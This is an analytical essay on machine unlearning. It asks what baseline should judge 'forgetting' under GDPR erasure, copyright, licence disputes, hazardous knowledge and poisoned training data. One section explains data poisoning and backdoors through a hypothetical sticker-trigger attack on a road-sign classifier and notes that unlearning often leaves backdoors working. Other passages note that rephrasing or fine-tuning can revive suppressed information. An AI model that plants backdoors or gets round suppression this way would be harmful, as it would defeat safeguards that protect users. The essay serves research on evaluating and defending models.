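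Yoon and colleagues would keep the term "machine unlearning" for removal, judged against a retrained model. They would call other methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, depending on the aim. For these other methods, a policy defines success, and someone has to choose it. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Similarly, a request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels or the films based on them.

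Loose use of the word also affects testing. Yoon and colleagues point out that some later studies use TOFU's invented authors without the retrained model and count any failure to give the right answer as forgetting.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the right to erasure in Article 17. People can require an organisation to erase personal data about them "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. The right has exceptions, such as for freedom of expression. As adopted, the Article doesn't mention models, retraining or any test of whether erasure has worked. It mentions cost only when describing a duty to tell other organisations about the request.

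CNIL, France's data protection authority, goes further in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) by applying the right to trained models as well as datasets, unless the model is anonymous. It calls retraining the most effective remedy and accepts robust output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. In one example, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that correctly describes what public figures do, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another, a person discovers that a model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of their claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

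To find out whether a model has retained someone's data, CNIL recommends querying it with carefully chosen prompts, which the person may help to supply. It warns that an answer may come from patterns in other people's data rather than from memorised text. Comparing the model with one retrained without the person's record could help to tell which, because if both gave the same answer about as often, the record would probably not be the cause. CNIL doesn't ask for this comparison. It also says that developers who cannot identify the people in their training data need not keep the data just to handle such requests, but they would need it to retrain the model.

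The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026, and public consultation closed on 30 October. The draft acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If sensitive data such as health information appears in a model's outputs, it calls for immediate measures such as stronger filters and asks developers to consider unlearning in the longer term. It says unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model", but doesn't specify what would count as a guarantee or which model to compare the unlearned one with.

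Shrishak (2025) comes closest to discussing the baseline in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the EDPB commissioned but that doesn't necessarily reflect its position. Shrishak writes that deleting the data and retraining implements the right effectively, but doubts that an unlearned model should have to be indistinguishable from a retrained one, since retraining can produce different models. This is a good objection to using a single retrained model as the standard, but a weaker one to comparing distributions, as the formal definitions do.

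Other guidance treats retraining and unlearning as possible remedies. Mondaq's *Inside the EDPS AI risk management framework for EU EUIs* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended unlearning techniques in November 2025. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), an earlier EDPB opinion allows authorities to order the erasure of a whole model, depending on whether erasure is proportionate and on factors such as whether retraining is possible.

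The right comparison therefore depends on the person's complaint. If they withdrew consent, they object to the use of their data, and success would mean that the model closely matches one retrained without that data. Cooper and colleagues note that suppressing outputs may then be irrelevant, and that correct guesses about the person may be acceptable if they rest on data that others agreed to share. A test that only checks whether the model outputs information about the person would mislead here, because their data can still influence a model that outputs nothing about them.

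If the complaint is that the model falsely accuses someone of a crime, comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one could mislead, because the retrained model might make the same accusation. Matching it would then not help the person. The relevant measure is how often the deployed system makes the accusation.

Membership inference attacks can mislead in both cases. Researchers often treat deletion as successful when an attack does no better than chance, but Shrishak points out that a well-built model may resist the attack anyway. The original model would then pass before any deletion, so an evaluator needs to run the attack on it too.

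### Copyright

In US copyright law, an important question is whether an output is "substantially similar" to the creative expression in a protected work. Cooper and colleagues show why a retrained model is a poor test of this. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, resembles a model retrained without Disney's own pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included visitors' photographs from places such as Disney World. After unlearning, a model could match such a baseline perfectly and still produce outputs that a court might find infringing.

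Measuring how rarely the mouse appears is closer to the legal question, but zero is not the right target either. The law permits some parodies and other fair uses, which no unlearning method can distinguish from infringing copies. Preventing every close resemblance might also stop the model from drawing other cartoon mice.

Retraining a model without a particular work may not show whether that work caused an output. Suppose an artist claims that a model copied a painting. The developer retrains the model without the painting, gets a similar picture and argues that the painting made no difference. This could matter in court because independent creation is a defence. Cooper and colleagues reject the argument because copies of the painting, or works derived from it, may remain in the training data. They also reject the reverse argument because, if the retrained model produces a different picture,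 the difference may come from randomness in training.

Chance is easier to account for than hidden copies of the painting. Training several models with the painting and several without it would show how much of the difference is due to chance, though this would be very expensive. Hidden copies would affect every model supposedly trained without the painting, so training more models would not help.

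### Licences and reasoning traces

A licence dispute may concern the use of data even if nobody objects to what the model says. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on reasoning traces, which are worked mathematical solutions, from another company's model. Several companies forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. The new model becomes better at mathematics, and the developer later has to remove the traces' influence.

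Yoon and colleagues call this improvement a derived capability, an ability that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond its examples. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse the questions in the traces. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| Model | Questions from the traces | New mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% |
| Trained to refuse | 0% | 70% |
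| Retrained without the traces | 55% | 50% |

The refusing model passes an output test because it never gives a forbidden answer. But it scores 55 points lower than the retrained model on the old questions and 20 points higher on the new ones. It has lost answers it could have worked out without the traces and kept an ability it gained from them.

On a typical benchmark, the second error would look like a success, because the unchanged 70% on new problems would suggest that unlearning had left general ability intact. Yoon and colleagues therefore want researchers to test derived capabilities separately from general usefulness. If part of the model's skill came from the forget set, a method that preserves all of that skill has failed to remove the data's influence.

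Only the retrained model can show how much of the skill came from the traces. If it had scored 70% on the new problems after learning from authorised textbooks, keeping the ability would have been correct. The comparison also depends on what replaces the traces. Retraining on the retain set puts nothing in their place, whereas a developer who had obeyed the licence might have bought other solutions and trained a model that scored 65%. Unlearning is defined by the first comparison, but someone estimating how much the developer gained by breaking the licence might reasonably prefer the second.

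### Hazardous knowledge

People who want a model to forget how to make a weapon care about what a user could do with the model. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should lose only step-by-step instructions or also the related chemistry. Cooper and colleagues add that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a school chemistry course. Retraining without the explicitly dangerous documents would leave that possibility open, so matching the retrained model wouldn't show that an unlearned model was safe.

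Users can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used such information well, which is a weakness in a model meant to withhold dangerous help.

When the goal is to prevent dangerous use, a more suitable baseline is what the same person could achieve without the model. Cooper and colleagues stress that the danger depends on what the user already knows. A harmless-looking detail about a reaction could complete an expert's recipe but be useless to a beginner. Someone with a good search engine might also find that detail without the model. Measuring how much the model helps requires people or realistic tasks, and a drop in quiz scores compared with the original model is only indirect evidence.

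A model trained without the hazardous text is still useful as the control in a relearning test. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Cooper and colleagues point out that system-level filters cannot be built into published weights, so whoever runs the model would have to add them.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave. If the misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, it is called a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker to a road-sign classifier's training data and labels them as speed limits. The attacker wants the classifier to misread any stop sign with such a sticker, including signs not in the planted pictures.

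Testing the classifier only on the planted pictures would therefore be misleading, because an unlearning method could change the classifier's answers to those pictures and leave the backdoor working everywhere else. A better test puts the sticker on new signs and compares the error rate with that of a model trained on clean data. As a hypothetical example, if the original model misreads 95% of these signs, the unlearned model 40% and the clean model 2%, the method has more than halved the error rate but the backdoor still works.

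Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which the forget set contained only poisoned examples. Across several kinds of attack and model, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the bad behaviour.

The retrained model suits poisoning better than any other reason for forgetting, because it is usually also the model the developer would like to have. Some attacks only make a model less accurate, and removing their effects should raise its accuracy. The common requirement that unlearning leave performance unchanged would be wrong for these attacks, since they have already lowered the original model's performance.

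This only works if the forget set contains all the poisoned pictures. If the developer finds 60 of 100 planted pictures, a model retrained without those 60 may still have the backdoor. An unlearned model that matched the retrained model would then meet the definition and remain dangerous. The developer should also compare the error rate on signs with the sticker with the rate on ordinary signs.

### When silence is enough

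One of several objections Yoon and colleagues answer is that people often want only to stop disclosure. A person whose address appears in a chatbot's answers may not care how the model would have turned out without it. The developer can add a filter quickly and test the system that people use. There is also legal precedent for this approach in a 2019 ruling, cited by Cooper and colleagues, in which the EU's highest court said Google should remove certain results from searches in member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

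Yoon and colleagues agree that silence is valuable and often sufficient, but say it isn't unlearning. They add that it can be fragile, because rephrasing a question, fine-tuning the model a little or storing its weights at lower precision can bring the information back. Even while the model stays silent, it may keep capabilities derived from that information.

The reply is right about what a developer may claim. But the point about fragility supports tougher tests of disclosure and doesn't show that those tests need a retrained model. Someone who wants an address to stay hidden should ask for tests that attack the whole system, including with rephrased questions. A retrained model might fail these tests if the address also appeared on a page that nobody had deleted.

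### Facts from other sources and invented answers

That possibility is itself an objection. Yoon and colleagues reply that a correctly unlearned model should be able to use information that is also in authorised data. Their reply is convincing for a licence dispute, because a company that withdraws its encyclopedia has no claim on facts that the model learned from another one.

A model retrained without the forget set is a less convincing baseline for personal data, because it may still learn about the person from a copy that the developer missed. Cooper and colleagues describe the difficulty of deciding which photographs a deletion request covers. The person may appear alone, with relatives, or in the background of a stranger's picture. If the forget set leaves out half of these photographs, the retrained model will still have trained on that half, and a close match with it would show only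 that the unlearned model had achieved the same incomplete deletion.

A retrained model may also invent answers because it lacks evidence. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is meant to remove the influence of data, not to make a model truthful. If the retrained model invents an answer, the unlearned one should do the same, and requiring it to decline is a separate policy.

This works as a definition, but meeting it is not enough for a developer. The EDPB's draft says that models expected to output personal data should comply with the GDPR's accuracy principle. A developer could therefore remove someone's records, match the retrained model and still have an accuracy problem because the model now makes up facts about that person.

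Training the model to refuse questions about that one person could reveal the deletion, as it could for the fictitious authors in TOFU. CNIL raises a similar concern about filters based on a list of people who have objected, and prefers general rules that keep personal data out of the outputs. With a general rule, the developer can test the two aims separately, first comparing the models without the filter, then checking what the filtered system discloses.

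### When nobody can retrain

The practical objection to a retrained baseline is that developers often cannot retrain a frontier model, because it costs too much or because the original procedure or detailed records of the data are missing. A standard that nobody can check seems a poor guide for developers, who still have to respond to deletion requests.

Yoon and colleagues reply that difficulty doesn't change the goal. In place of full retraining, they suggest using a checkpoint from before exposure, repeating only the fine-tuning stage that used the forget set, or running the comparison on a smaller model. Researchers without a good substitute should make a weaker claim, such as non-disclosure.

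This works well for data that entered during fine-tuning. For data from the main training run, it is mostly useful for identifying claims researchers should not make. Results from a small model may also not carry over to a large one. Shrishak reports that large language models are more vulnerable to membership inference attacks than small ones, so a method that looks adequate on a small model could leave more traces of the data in a larger one.

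Another suggestion is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this if each term comes with its own guarantee and baseline. They thereby concede most of the dispute about the word, but keep the more useful demand that anyone who claims a model has forgotten something should state what they are comparing the model with.

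Courts and regulators may not require proof that a model matches one retrained without the data. Cooper and colleagues expect them to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to remove the data and suppress related outputs, and CNIL already weighs the cost of retraining against the risk to the person. Under a standard based on effort, a developer could comply even if the model still differs greatly from a retrained one.
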